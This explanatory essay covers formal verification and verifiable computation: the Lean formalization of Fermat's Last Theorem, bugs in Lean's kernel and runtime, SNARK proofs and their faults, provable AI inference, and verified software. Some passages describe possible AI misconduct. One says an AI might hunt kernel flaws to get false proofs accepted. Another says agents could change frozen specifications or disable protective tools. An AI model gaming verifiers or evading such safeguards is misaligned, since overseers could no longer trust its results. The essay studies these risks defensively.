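The protection does require a check of the whole graph, and Prove2Me checked each proof only against the statements directly beneath it. If one theorem relied on a second and the second relied on the first, both could pass that test without either being established. Two processes that rely on each other can sometimes justify their promises one time step at a time, but a proof has no time steps, so the graph must contain no loops. When the platform marked the theorem as proved, a Claude agent told the team to call it only "proved on prove2me" until an independent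 recheck had finished. Anthropic then ran several further checks:

| Check | What it confirmed |
|---|---|
| Recompiling all 29,511 theorems outside the platform | Each proof compiles from its source code |
| Building everything as one Lean project | The final theorem rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved placeholders, and implies the version of Fermat's theorem in Mathlib, the main Lean library |
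| Running comparator, a tool from Lean's developers | The theorem is exactly the one in a short reference file, and the whole proof passes Lean's kernel again |
| Running nanoda, a separately written kernel | A second program accepts every step |

### Buzzard's verdict

Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself. He told Anthropic that the work was an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and that the agents' output was now robust enough for others to build on. He predicted in a post on the Xena blog, *FLT* (2026), that machines would soon formalize new research as it appears and expose incomplete arguments in his own field.

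He also wrote that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about Fermat's theorem from the result, since he was already 99.9 per cent sure that the existing proof was right. He still has work to do on his own project, because he promised his funder to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to create a document through which people can explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will produce such a document.

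The Anthropic proof would be hard to read or reuse. In an assessment Anthropic published, Claude notes that the files have no comments and that roughly two in five theorem statements repeat one from another file. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Mathlib does not currently accept reviews by AI and already has about 3,000 proposed additions open. People still have to decide whether a proof that the kernel has shown to be correct is worth keeping and learning from.

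### When the formal statement is wrong

A kernel checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the file, not that the statement matches the intended theorem. The risk of a mismatch is unusually low for Fermat's Last Theorem because its statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anyone who learns a little notation can compare the formal statement with the original.

The intermediate results are harder to judge. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had one AI agent compare parts of the proof with the published papers and a second challenge its findings. The paper that the proof follows defines a modular curve through equivalent geometric properties, such as a map onto it from a standard curve. The Lean definition requires two lists of numbers to agree. Asher found no formal proof connecting the two definitions, but did not establish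 any mathematical error either.

The difference can't affect Fermat's theorem, whose statement doesn't involve modular curves. It would matter to someone using the intermediate theorem for another purpose, so Anthropic's documentation warns people not to cite these results as formalizations of the general classical theorems.

A statement can also be true for a trivial reason. Jason Rute warned in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of the Lean community's discussions, that a proof can look convincing because of inconsistent variables placed before the theorem. If a theorem assumes that a number is both less than 3 and greater than 5, any conclusion follows, and the kernel will rightly accept the proof even though no number meets the assumption.

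A blueprint written by people does not remove the problem, because someone still has to translate it into Lean. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* recommends treating new definitions with as much suspicion as new axioms. This is sensible for any result whose statement depends on them, since a bad definition can turn the statement into one that is easy to prove but not what anyone intended.

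### When the checker is wrong

The other part that stays unverified is the trusted base. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a flaw that came to light in July 2026. The kernel failed to check one condition on a complicated kind of definition, so a malicious program running inside Lean could make the kernel accept a proof that 0 = 1, from which any statement can be proved. On 25 July, someone used the flaw to publish a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. A Lean user traced the trick three days later, and de Moura submitted a fix the same day.

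The forged proof showed no suspicious axioms, and nanoda accepted it too, so the two checkers did not fail independently. Thomas points out that Lean has no full mathematical specification of its logic, and the kernel's behaviour effectively defines the rules. This is one possible reason for the shared failure, since someone who writes a second kernel may repeat the first one's mistakes.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits reported a different problem in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. One of Lean's functions for cutting up text had a logical definition and a compiled version that disagreed. For an extremely distant position in the text, the definition returned nothing, while the compiled version returned the entire text. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault, because the trick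 works only if a proof relies on the compiler, and Lean then lists an extra axiom. The problem affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in a test release of 4.34.0.

Whether either problem could have affected the Anthropic proof depends partly on which software versions Anthropic used. Anthropic reports upgrading from Lean 4.30, which had the July flaw, to 4.33, but does not say which version each recheck used. It upgraded before the September release and ran comparator and nanoda on the released files, so these tools probably checked the 4.33 version of the proof. Lean 4.33 came out after the July fix and should include it. Anthropic does not give a version number for nanoda.

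The September problem is easier to rule out. Lean 4.33 had it, but Anthropic's build fails if the final theorem uses any axiom beyond the standard three, so the theorem cannot have relied on the compiler in this way.

The Next Web reports that Buzzard checked for cheating by having an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent found about 100 such lines. Buzzard inspected them himself and found that they only defined a shortcut for writing proofs. This is good evidence against an exploit like the one in July, which needed a malicious program, although it relies on the agent having flagged every relevant line. Buzzard considers it extremely unlikely that a hack completed the proof.

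For a proof this large, a kernel still has a considerable advantage over human referees. If referees missed an error in only one of every 10,000 theorems, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all 29,511 were correct would be about 5 per cent. A kernel applies the same rules every time, so its reliability doesn't decline in this way as theorems accumulate. But an AI may search for a flaw in the kernel that lets a false proof through.

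De Moura says of such exploits, "This is going to keep happening." Max and Thomas agree, but they have bet $256 on how quickly people will notice. Max predicts that within a year an AI-generated proof of a significant result will pass comparator and still take experts at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. Thomas thinks this won't happen, because exploits usually require conspicuous code and Lean programmers have many ways to inspect a suspicious proof.

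### The Navier-Stokes claim

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that it had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. Computational Complexity reported that OpenAI had fully formulated its results in Lean. If a sound kernel accepts the proof and the proof uses only the standard axioms, the formal statement is a theorem.

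Lean cannot check whether that formal statement matches the prize problem, and this is harder to judge than for Fermat's theorem because the statement has to define smooth flows, derivatives and energy. Suppose the problem were formalized as whether every smooth flow stays smooth, without requiring the fluid's total energy to be finite. Then a fluid filling all of space could move as a single block and reach infinite speed within a second, pushed by a pressure that grows without limit with distance. This flow satisfies the equations, so a proof of a few lines would appear to solve the problem, and the kernel would accept it. A commenter on the post thought an incorrectly coded statement was a more likely source of error than a bug in Lean, and presumed that people had checked this one carefully.

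A Lean proof also doesn't determine who deserves credit. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster described the progress he had made with Levent Alpöge and his dealings with the company. The three results he made public had Lean-verified proofs, and he held back another because its verification had not finished. Commenters then argued about OpenAI's conduct and whether its solution had advanced the science.

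The prize remains undecided. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers it, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so passing a kernel's check is not enough to win it.

### What most other projects lack

For Fermat's theorem, the requirement and the specification are the same. People wanted to know whether a statement about whole numbers follows from the axioms, and the kernel checks exactly that. Meeting this goal doesn't depend on any assumption about cables, patients or visitors. The statement takes one line to write and the proof takes 13 million, so people can examine the statement, which is the part that needs human judgement.

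Adding a new theorem to a library also cannot make an old one false, whereas joining two secure computer systems can expose a secret. Integration work is unusually easy to check too. A flaw in a hospital network can go unnoticed until an intruder uses it, but when Anthropic upgraded Lean, the team could find the broken proof files by compiling them. About 19 per cent of the files needed individual repair.

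Finally, if a mathematical plan omits a necessary lemma, the omission is visible because the theorem that depends on it stays unproved. The hospital, however, may have a complete set of valid certificates and still be unsafe because someone forgot a necessary security measure.

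## Can one proof cover a whole computation from input to output?

Suppose the hospital pays an outside company to run a long analysis of its patient records. The company could save money by running a cheaper program or analysing only a sample, and its results might look just as plausible. If the hospital repeated the analysis to check, it would have little reason to pay the company. With verifiable computation, the company (the prover) runs the program and returns the output with a proof that this program gives this output on this input. The hospital (the verifier) checks the proof with much less work than running the program would take.

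Lean's kernel examines every step of a proof, but here the verifier makes a few random checks, which leave a tiny chance of accepting a false result. Researchers worked out the theory in the 1980s and 1990s, but Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) notes that a naive implementation would have taken trillions of years to prove even a very short computation.

### Checking a matrix product

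In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published one of the simplest random checks, which tests whether a matrix C (a grid of numbers) is the product of two other matrices, A and B. The verifier picks a random list *r* of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by *r* and then A by the result, and compares the answer with C times *r*.

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover returns a C with 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists:

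| *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

Half of the lists expose the mistake, and at least half do for larger matrices. If C is wrong in row *i* and column *j*, then whatever the other entries of *r* are, the errors in row *i* can cancel for at most one of the two values of entry *j*. A correct product always passes, and the chance that a wrong one passes twenty independent trials is at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

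Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications, while a trial takes at most 3*n*². When *n* is 10,000, recomputing the product takes a trillion multiplications, and twenty trials take at most six billion.

The test works only if the prover cannot predict *r*. A prover who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C.

### How a short proof works

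Freivalds' test works only for matrix products, and the verifier has to read all three matrices. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) can cover any program, and the prover sends it as a single short message. The word "argument" means that convincing proofs of false statements exist, but finding one should take more computing power than anyone has.

Suppose a program starts with 3 and repeats one step three times, squaring the current number and adding 1. Proof systems use a finite set of numbers, so the arithmetic here wraps around at 97, as hours do at 12. The program's values are 3, 10, 4 (because 101 − 97 = 4) and 17.

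The prover first turns the program into constraints, which are equations that hold only if every step is correct. In this example there are three, each requiring the next value to equal the square of the previous value, plus 1. Other operations are harder to express as equations. To show that *x* is not zero, for example, the prover can supply a number *h* such that *x* × *h* = 1, which is impossible if *x* is zero (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024, *SoK*).

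Next, the prover turns the constraints into a statement about polynomials. Some polynomial T of degree 3 or less takes the values 3, 10, 4 and 17 at *s* = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The constraints require T(*s* + 1) − T(*s*)² − 1 to be zero at *s* = 0, 1 and 2. That happens exactly when *s*(*s* − 1)(*s* − 2) divides it, so the prover needs to find a polynomial Q for which

T(*s* + 1) − T(*s*)² − 1 = *s*(*s* − 1)(*s* − 2) × Q(*s*)

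A program with a billion steps would still give one equation of this kind.

The prover then sends a commitment to T and Q, a short cryptographic fingerprint that stops the prover from changing the polynomials later. The verifier picks a random *s*, and the prover returns T(*s*), T(*s* + 1) and Q(*s*), with evidence that these values match the commitment. If *s* is 4, T(4) is 81, T(5) is 34 and Q(4) is 19, so both sides of the equation equal 68. The verifier also checks that T(0) is the input, 3, and T(3) is the claimed output, 17.

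If the prover claims an output of 18, the last constraint fails and no Q makes the two sides identical. Two different polynomials of degree *d* or less agree at no more than *d* points. The two sides here have degree at most 6, so a check at a random point among 97 numbers misses the false claim with probability at most 6/97. Katz's *ZK Proofs* explains the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, which gives a similar bound for polynomials in several variables. Real systems use far larger sets of numbers. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) draws these random values from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so even two different polynomials of degree one billion would agree at a random point with probability below 2⁻⁹⁴. Many systems, including Solberg's, also use the sum-check protocol. a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol* describes how it reduces a sum over a huge number of inputs to an evaluation at one random point.

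The last step removes the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. In the Fiat–Shamir transformation, the prover computes *s* by applying a hash function, which scrambles data unpredictably, to everything it has sent so far. It therefore can't learn *s* before fixing its polynomials, but it can change them and try again. With a 6 in 97 chance each time, a cheating prover would succeed after about 16 attempts. Designers express the number of attempts needed in bits, so 100-bit security means about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts.

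### Certifying the joins

Now suppose the hospital's analysis has three stages: exporting the records, cleaning them and calculating infection rates. Separate proofs of the three stages could all be valid even if the third stage ran on last year's cleaned file. Chaliasos and colleagues call this a proof composition error. The verifier should have checked that parts of one proof matched parts of another, but it wasn't required to.

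Paul Valiant's incrementally verifiable computation (2008) puts the matching inside the proof. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can prove that it did the checking. If *zᵢ* is the file after stage *i*, the proof for that stage establishes that

- *zᵢ* is what the stage's program gives on some file *zᵢ₋₁*, and
- the verifier accepts the previous stage's proof for that same *zᵢ₋₁*.

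Nobody can swap in a different file between stages, because both statements refer to the same file. The hospital checks only the last proof. That proof stays short however many stages there are, because each proof covers only one stage and one run of the verifier.

Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer extended this in 2010 to proof-carrying data, in which the stages can branch and merge and belong to parties who don't trust one another. A laboratory and a pharmacy could each send the hospital a file with a proof attached. The hospital would combine the files and attach a proof that it had followed the agreed rule and that both incoming proofs were valid. Whoever received the result could verify its entire history by checking that one proof. The certificate then covers the composition argument and the passing of data between programs, which stay unverified in most projects.

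The method for nesting the proofs still has to be sound. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, a post for the Ethereum Foundation, Kadianakis (2025) writes that each team nests them differently, "with lots of glue in between", and asks for a formal security argument by the end of 2026. A nested proof is also only as trustworthy as its weakest layer. Chaliasos and colleagues give the example of Polygon, which wraps a proof that needs no secret setup inside one that does. Anyone who kept the setup's secret could forge the outer proof.

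### What proofs cost in 2026

Ethereum, a public ledger, has driven much of the recent progress. Its participants check a new block of transactions about every 12 seconds by rerunning every transaction in it, which a proof attached to each block would make unnecessary. In May 2025, the company Succinct proved 93 per cent of a sample of 10,000 blocks in real time with 200 graphics cards, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. By July 2026, four newer cards were enough. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reports that a preview release from the company Axiom took five seconds on average and finished 99 per cent of blocks within 9.7 seconds, with proofs under 300 kB. An earlier version running on 16 cards cost about a cent per block, according to *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, 2026).

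These are the companies' own measurements, and the overhead remains large. According to figures in Sun's *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0* (2026), 16 graphics cards could prove the work of a simple processor running at 139 MHz in January 2026. One core of an ordinary laptop runs at several thousand MHz. The overhead also varies by operation, and *The Hunt* looks for "prover killer" blocks, which are full of operations that take little computation to run but a lot to prove.

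Proofs of neural network computations took longer to become practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove each token from a model with 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). In November 2026, Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, which handles the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. The table compares the figures in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) with those for Solberg's system, Sable.

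| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Parameters used for each token | About 17 billion of 400 billion | All 32 billion |
| Text covered by the proof | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB |
| Checking time on one processor core | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Proving compared with ordinary running | 72 to 94 times the cost | 41 to 50 times the time |
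| Keeps the parameters secret | Yes | No |

FlashProve proves the larger model, but Sable's model uses nearly twice as many parameters per token. The overheads are not directly comparable because Anthropic measured against a widely used commercial-grade engine, while Solberg measured against Sable's own engine. An older system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

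Checking is also slow. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove its 4,096 tokens, so the original computation took about two seconds on a graphics card. Checking the proof takes longer than that, but the verifier needs only one ordinary processor core and no copy of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs much less computation, in which the prover commits to all the network's internal values and then reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds but misses any error off the path.

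Both large systems also prove the computation of a slightly different model from the one people normally use. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and their results can change with the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A proof needs an exact function, so both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic. Solberg found that the converted Qwen model's first choice of token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions. Conversion affects test scores less, and two related models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test. But a provider can't keep running the usual version and add proofs afterwards. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from the ordinary version of Llama matched the whole-number version's first choice at every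 position.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token of the reply. An optional setting covers every token, but to a looser standard, and Solberg points out that a reply someone has cut short would still pass as a shorter reply.

### Faults in working proof systems

Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities reported in SNARK systems between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 124 could let a prover get a false statement accepted.

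| Where the fault was | Reported faults | Could let false statements pass |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints written by developers | 99 | 94 |
| Prover, verifier and setup software | 23 | 17 |
| Application around the proof system | 13 | 11 |
| Compiler that produces the constraints | 6 | 2 |

Nearly all the faults in the first row were missing or weak constraints. Suppose a program takes the square root of 9, and the developer writes the constraint *y*² = 9. The program gives 3, but if numbers wrap around at 97, 94 also satisfies the constraint because it behaves like −3. A dishonest prover can use 94 instead and still produce a valid proof. Testing the program won't reveal the problem, since an honest prover always uses 3.

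Most of the 141 reports came from security audits, and many had no working exploit, so the table shows where developers make mistakes, not how often systems fail. Even a very simple mistake can be serious. According to the security firm zkSecurity, a programmer in 2019 used an operator that assigned a value without constraining it, which could have let a thief empty Tornado Cash, a service for private cryptocurrency payments.

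Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no malicious attack on a live system. The first known attack came in February 2026, when someone took about $5,000 from a private payment pool called Veil by exploiting a fault in its verifier. zkSecurity says earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed. Nobody knows, for example, whether anyone used a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash to create counterfeit coins.

One defence is to require proofs from two different systems, which helps only if they don't share a fault. Between late 2025 and early 2026, researchers at the security firm OtterSec found the same kind of mistake in six systems by different teams, according to Rekt News' *Default Settings*. Each left a value out of the hash that produces the random challenge. This would be like letting the prover in the example above choose the claimed output after learning *s*.

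*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) shows a deeper weakness in the Fiat–Shamir transformation. For one widely studied protocol, an attacker can construct programs whose false outputs pass the check whatever hash function the system uses. Bruce Schneier considered the result important in theory but did not expect practical attacks to follow (*New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier on Security).

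Developers have since put more effort into proving that their systems are secure. Many had relied on mathematical conjectures that researchers then disproved, and Kadianakis warns that an advertised 100 bits of security might be only 80, which would make forgery about a million times easier. The Ethereum Foundation therefore set a target of 128 provable bits by the end of 2026. Axiom claims 100 for its July release. FlashProve's developers proved their protocol sound in Lean, but they do not promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the running code match. At Succinct, Claude formalized the main theorems behind a new proof tool. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal calls the result strong evidence but no substitute for peer review.

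### Valid proofs of wrong conclusions

Even a flawless proof system can certify a false conclusion. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether a new hand-washing routine has reduced infections. The infection rate was 40 in 1,000 patients in both the month before the change and the month after, so the routine made no difference. The company runs the three-stage analysis and supplies one proof for the whole chain.

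If the wards were short of staff in the second month and tested fewer patients, they might have recorded only 20 infections. The analysis would then report a fall from 4 per cent to 2, and the proof would be valid because the program does give 2 per cent on that file. A digital signature from the wards would show who supplied the file and that nobody had changed it since, but the count would still be wrong.

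The result can also be wrong when every record is true. Suppose the cleaning program discards any record without a discharge date, and 20 of the infected patients are still in hospital when the company exports the file. That leaves 20 infections among 980 patients, again about 2 per cent. A separate proof that the program meets its specification would not help if the specification says to discard incomplete records.

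A dishonest company could also run twenty different analyses and deliver only the one with the most welcome result. If the analyses were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64 per cent. The proof for the delivered analysis would be valid, and the hospital would never see the other nineteen. To prevent this, the hospital has to settle the program and the data before anyone sees a result.

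Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose a framework in which an AI system returns each answer with a proof that the answer follows from signed inputs under rules published by a named authority. Before acting on the answer, the user records a commitment to the rules, the answer and the proof in a ledger that nobody can rewrite, so that none of them can be swapped later. One of their examples is a tax calculation. A proof could show that the tax follows from the declared income, but it would be just as valid if the taxpayer had left out half their income. Avni and colleagues explicitly place the authenticity of inputs and the correctness of specifications outside the framework's scope.

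The same limit applies to proofs about neural networks. FlashProve can help an outside evaluator confirm that the model it tested is the one customers are using. But if an untrusted oracle gives a false or manipulative answer, its operator can prove that the answer came from the oracle as easily as if it were true.

These proofs are more useful against an untrusted AI when the program they cover is a checker. A contractor could prove that a network verification tool had accepted the hospital's firewall files, so the hospital wouldn't need to run the tool.

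## What goes wrong in software whose parts have been proved correct?

A hospital may keep its patient records on several servers so that doctors can still read them when one fails. The servers must agree on the order of every change, even if messages between them arrive late, arrive twice or disappear. Programmers often make mistakes in the protocols for this, so several research groups have built servers with machine-checked proofs that the protocol code is correct.

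Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched three of these systems (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) for bugs that the proofs had missed. They read the code and specifications, and they ran the servers while a test program duplicated messages, reordered them and made disk operations fail. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, none of them in a protocol, although they had looked specifically for protocol bugs.

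| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim (a thin layer of unverified code between the verified program and the operating system) | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A server that carries out the same request twice would still pass |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool approves any program if the prover crashes |

The crash in the first row affected Verdi, whose server received requests over TCP, a standard internet protocol. TCP delivers bytes in the right order, but a single read may return only part of a message. Verdi's shim treated the result of one read as the whole request. If a workstation sent an update of 2,000 bytes and the first read returned 1,400, the server failed to decode the fragment and crashed. The fix is to keep reading until the request is complete. The protocol proof was valid, but it covered only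 what happens after a complete request arrives.

Other shim bugs involved disks and memory. Verdi's server erased its old backup of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. A server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind could also crash the server it was trying to catch up with, because the function that listed the missing requests ran out of memory. Verdi's tools had generated that function from verified code, but the proof covered the function's result and not its memory use.

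One of the specification bugs concerned duplicate messages. If the network delivers "dispense one dose" twice, the pharmacy should dispense one dose. IronFleet's server discarded duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the application could remove duplicates itself. This division of labour is reasonable only if whoever writes the application knows about it.

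The tool bugs were more alarming. IronFleet came with a prover that crashed at startup because some of its library files were incompatible. The build tool read a message reporting no errors and stopped reading before the message that the prover had crashed, so it would have approved a program containing a false claim.

Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports from four deployed systems without such proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were research prototypes with fewer features, and three systems with 16 bugs make a small sample. They also did not search the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier for bugs, so the study is not evidence that those parts were sound. Still, there is good reason to expect few bugs in verified code, because a bug survives only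 if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains another mistake that hides it.

### A compiler and an operating system kernel

In 2011, a team at the University of Utah reported a similar pattern in compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions. The team generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and looked for differing results. It reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stage, which rewrites a program to make it faster. The team found none in CompCert's middle stage after about six years of processor time on the search.

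Six of the bugs found in CompCert were in the unverified code that reads the C program. One of them made a compiled program treat −1 as larger than a number that could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs produced instructions containing a number too big for its 16-bit field, because CompCert's mathematical description of the processor left out the limit. No proof based on that description would have revealed the error, but the next tool in the chain rejected the faulty instructions. CompCert's main developer later extended the proofs to cover more of the code that reads C, partly in response to the Utah reports.

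seL4 is a small operating system kernel that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Its developers' *What the Proofs Assume* lists places where faults could still occur, including about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proofs also assume that the hardware works and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. Some devices, such as many network cards, can write to memory directly, so the proofs apply to a machine with such a card only if someone has also verified the card's driver.

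Another assumption is known to be false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel, but the model leaves out timing. Information might therefore leak through how long an operation takes. The developers tell readers who worry about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, because those are much more likely to cause problems.

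This degree of assurance has taken a lot of work. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) lists six person-years for CompCert and 31.2 for seL4. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), seL4's engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming.

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. The ImperialViolet author wrote part of a decompression program and found that several language models could prove strong properties of it in about 20 minutes. Some of the code had to be rewritten to make it easier to prove, and the author cautions that the effort may grow quickly in larger systems. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) reports that asking an AI agent to specify and verify its own code raised the cost on all five components tested, but never to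 more than about 2.9 times the original. That experiment used one model and three runs per condition.

Unproved code is getting cheaper too. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) notes that Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and that nobody was proving it correct.

### Testing a program that AI wrote and proved

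Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved much of it correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This theorem alone would also be true of two programs that left the data unchanged, and it doesn't cover files made by other compressors. Other proofs cover the standard compression format.

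In April 2026, a researcher asked a Claude agent to attack a program that had been verified in Lean. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes explains that the agent received the code without its theorems or documentation because it might give up if it knew the code was verified. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it fail. After about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it had found two faults, both in code that the proofs did not cover.

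One bug was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. Each archive records the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A 156-byte archive could list a size of several billion gigabytes and crash the program.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + *n* bytes. Computers usually store such numbers in 64 bits, so totals wrap around to 0 at 2⁶⁴. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but lets the program read far more data into them, which can overwrite whatever is stored next in memory. Like the flaws in Lean's proof-checking kernel, this fault is in the trusted base, but it affects running programs rather than the checking of proofs.

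A 156-byte archive could also trigger this fault through the same unchecked size. Checking the size against the file would have stopped both attacks on lean-zip, but other Lean programs would still have had the faulty runtime.

The agent found no memory errors in the Lean code itself, which is impressive for a compression library but only partial evidence of the proofs' value. Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in programs with no theorems. The agent's tools also mainly detected crashes and memory errors, so they were less likely to catch a file that decompressed into the wrong text, which is the kind of mistake the theorems rule out.

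It is also easy to lose track of what the proofs cover. The kirancodes post describes the code given to the agent as "purely the verified code", then explains that the archive reader was never verified.

### Keeping a list of what is still trusted

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this confusion. Each result comes with a trust manifest, which lists everything unproved that the result depends on, such as an assumed fact or an unverified program that reads input files. A tool compares the manifest with the code and raises an error if the code skips a proof and the manifest doesn't list the omission.

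AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, and no human reviewed either. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications. The system then froze the specifications so the agents writing the programs could not weaken what they had to prove.

The programs check the answers of solvers, which decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Security tools often rely on a solver's answer that the conditions cannot all be true, for example when the conditions describe a successful attack. A mistaken answer would hide a real attack, so the system accepts an answer only if the solver supplies a certificate that a verified checker accepts.

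The agents wrote 44,653 lines of mathematics and proofs and 87,245 lines of verified program code. The specifications for human review are about 5,100 lines long, and half of those lines translate the other half into a second language. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 small software packages. But 17 of the packages were Philipp's own examples and the other three were the checkers themselves, so this doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's software. For another type of solver, two separately written checkers both accepted 15,662 proofs from 15,693 runs.

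Comparing the new checkers with existing tools revealed faults in three older proof checkers and five solvers. One of the older checkers, drat-trim, followed a programming convention that treats numbers with a leading zero as base eight, so it read −010 as −8. Given the conditions "variable 8 is true" and "variable 10 is false", written as 8 and −010, it processed them as requiring variable 8 to be both true and false. It therefore accepted a proof that the two conditions contradict each other, although they don't.

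A solver called Sundance made a different mistake by ignoring commands that withdraw earlier conditions. If a user required *x* = 1, withdrew that condition and then required *x* = 2, Sundance proved that *x* cannot be both 1 and 2. The proof was valid, but the user had asked only whether *x* could be 2. Philipp reported faults to the maintainers of five tools on 18 November 2026, and within three days two of the teams had fixed some or all of the faults in their tools.

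Philipp's own system had similar faults. Two of its programs read the same file but divided a specially written name into symbols differently, which allowed a false result to pass every check. The agents' tests had all passed, and a separate agent found the problem only in the fourth round of review.

Philipp also planted faults to see which safeguards would catch them. The verified checkers rejected every false proof, but the test revealed six gaps in the surrounding software and procedures. For example, an agent could change a frozen specification by using an ordinary system command instead of an editor, and a planted change could make a checker print "verified" after rejecting a proof. Philipp closed these gaps, but the protective tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that found another gap could disable them. Almost all the agents also used the same model,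 so a misunderstanding shared by the writer and the reviewer of a specification could go unnoticed.

### Testing the boundary

In these cases, proof largely eliminated the kind of error it addressed, and most of the remaining faults were at the boundary between verified code and everything else. That boundary is often small. In the systems Fonseca and colleagues studied, the shims, specifications and supporting tools were typically a few hundred lines each. The proof also specifies what the code at the boundary must do, such as deliver complete messages and preserve records after a crash, so testers can focus on those requirements without running the whole system.

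Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests along these lines that detects 13 of their 16 bugs. They designed the tests after finding the bugs, so this is not a fair estimate of how many new bugs the tests would catch. One test looks for weak specifications by disabling parts of a program at random and verifying it again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may omit something important. This method rediscovered the missing rule about duplicate messages, although one function needed an average of 8,015 attempts.

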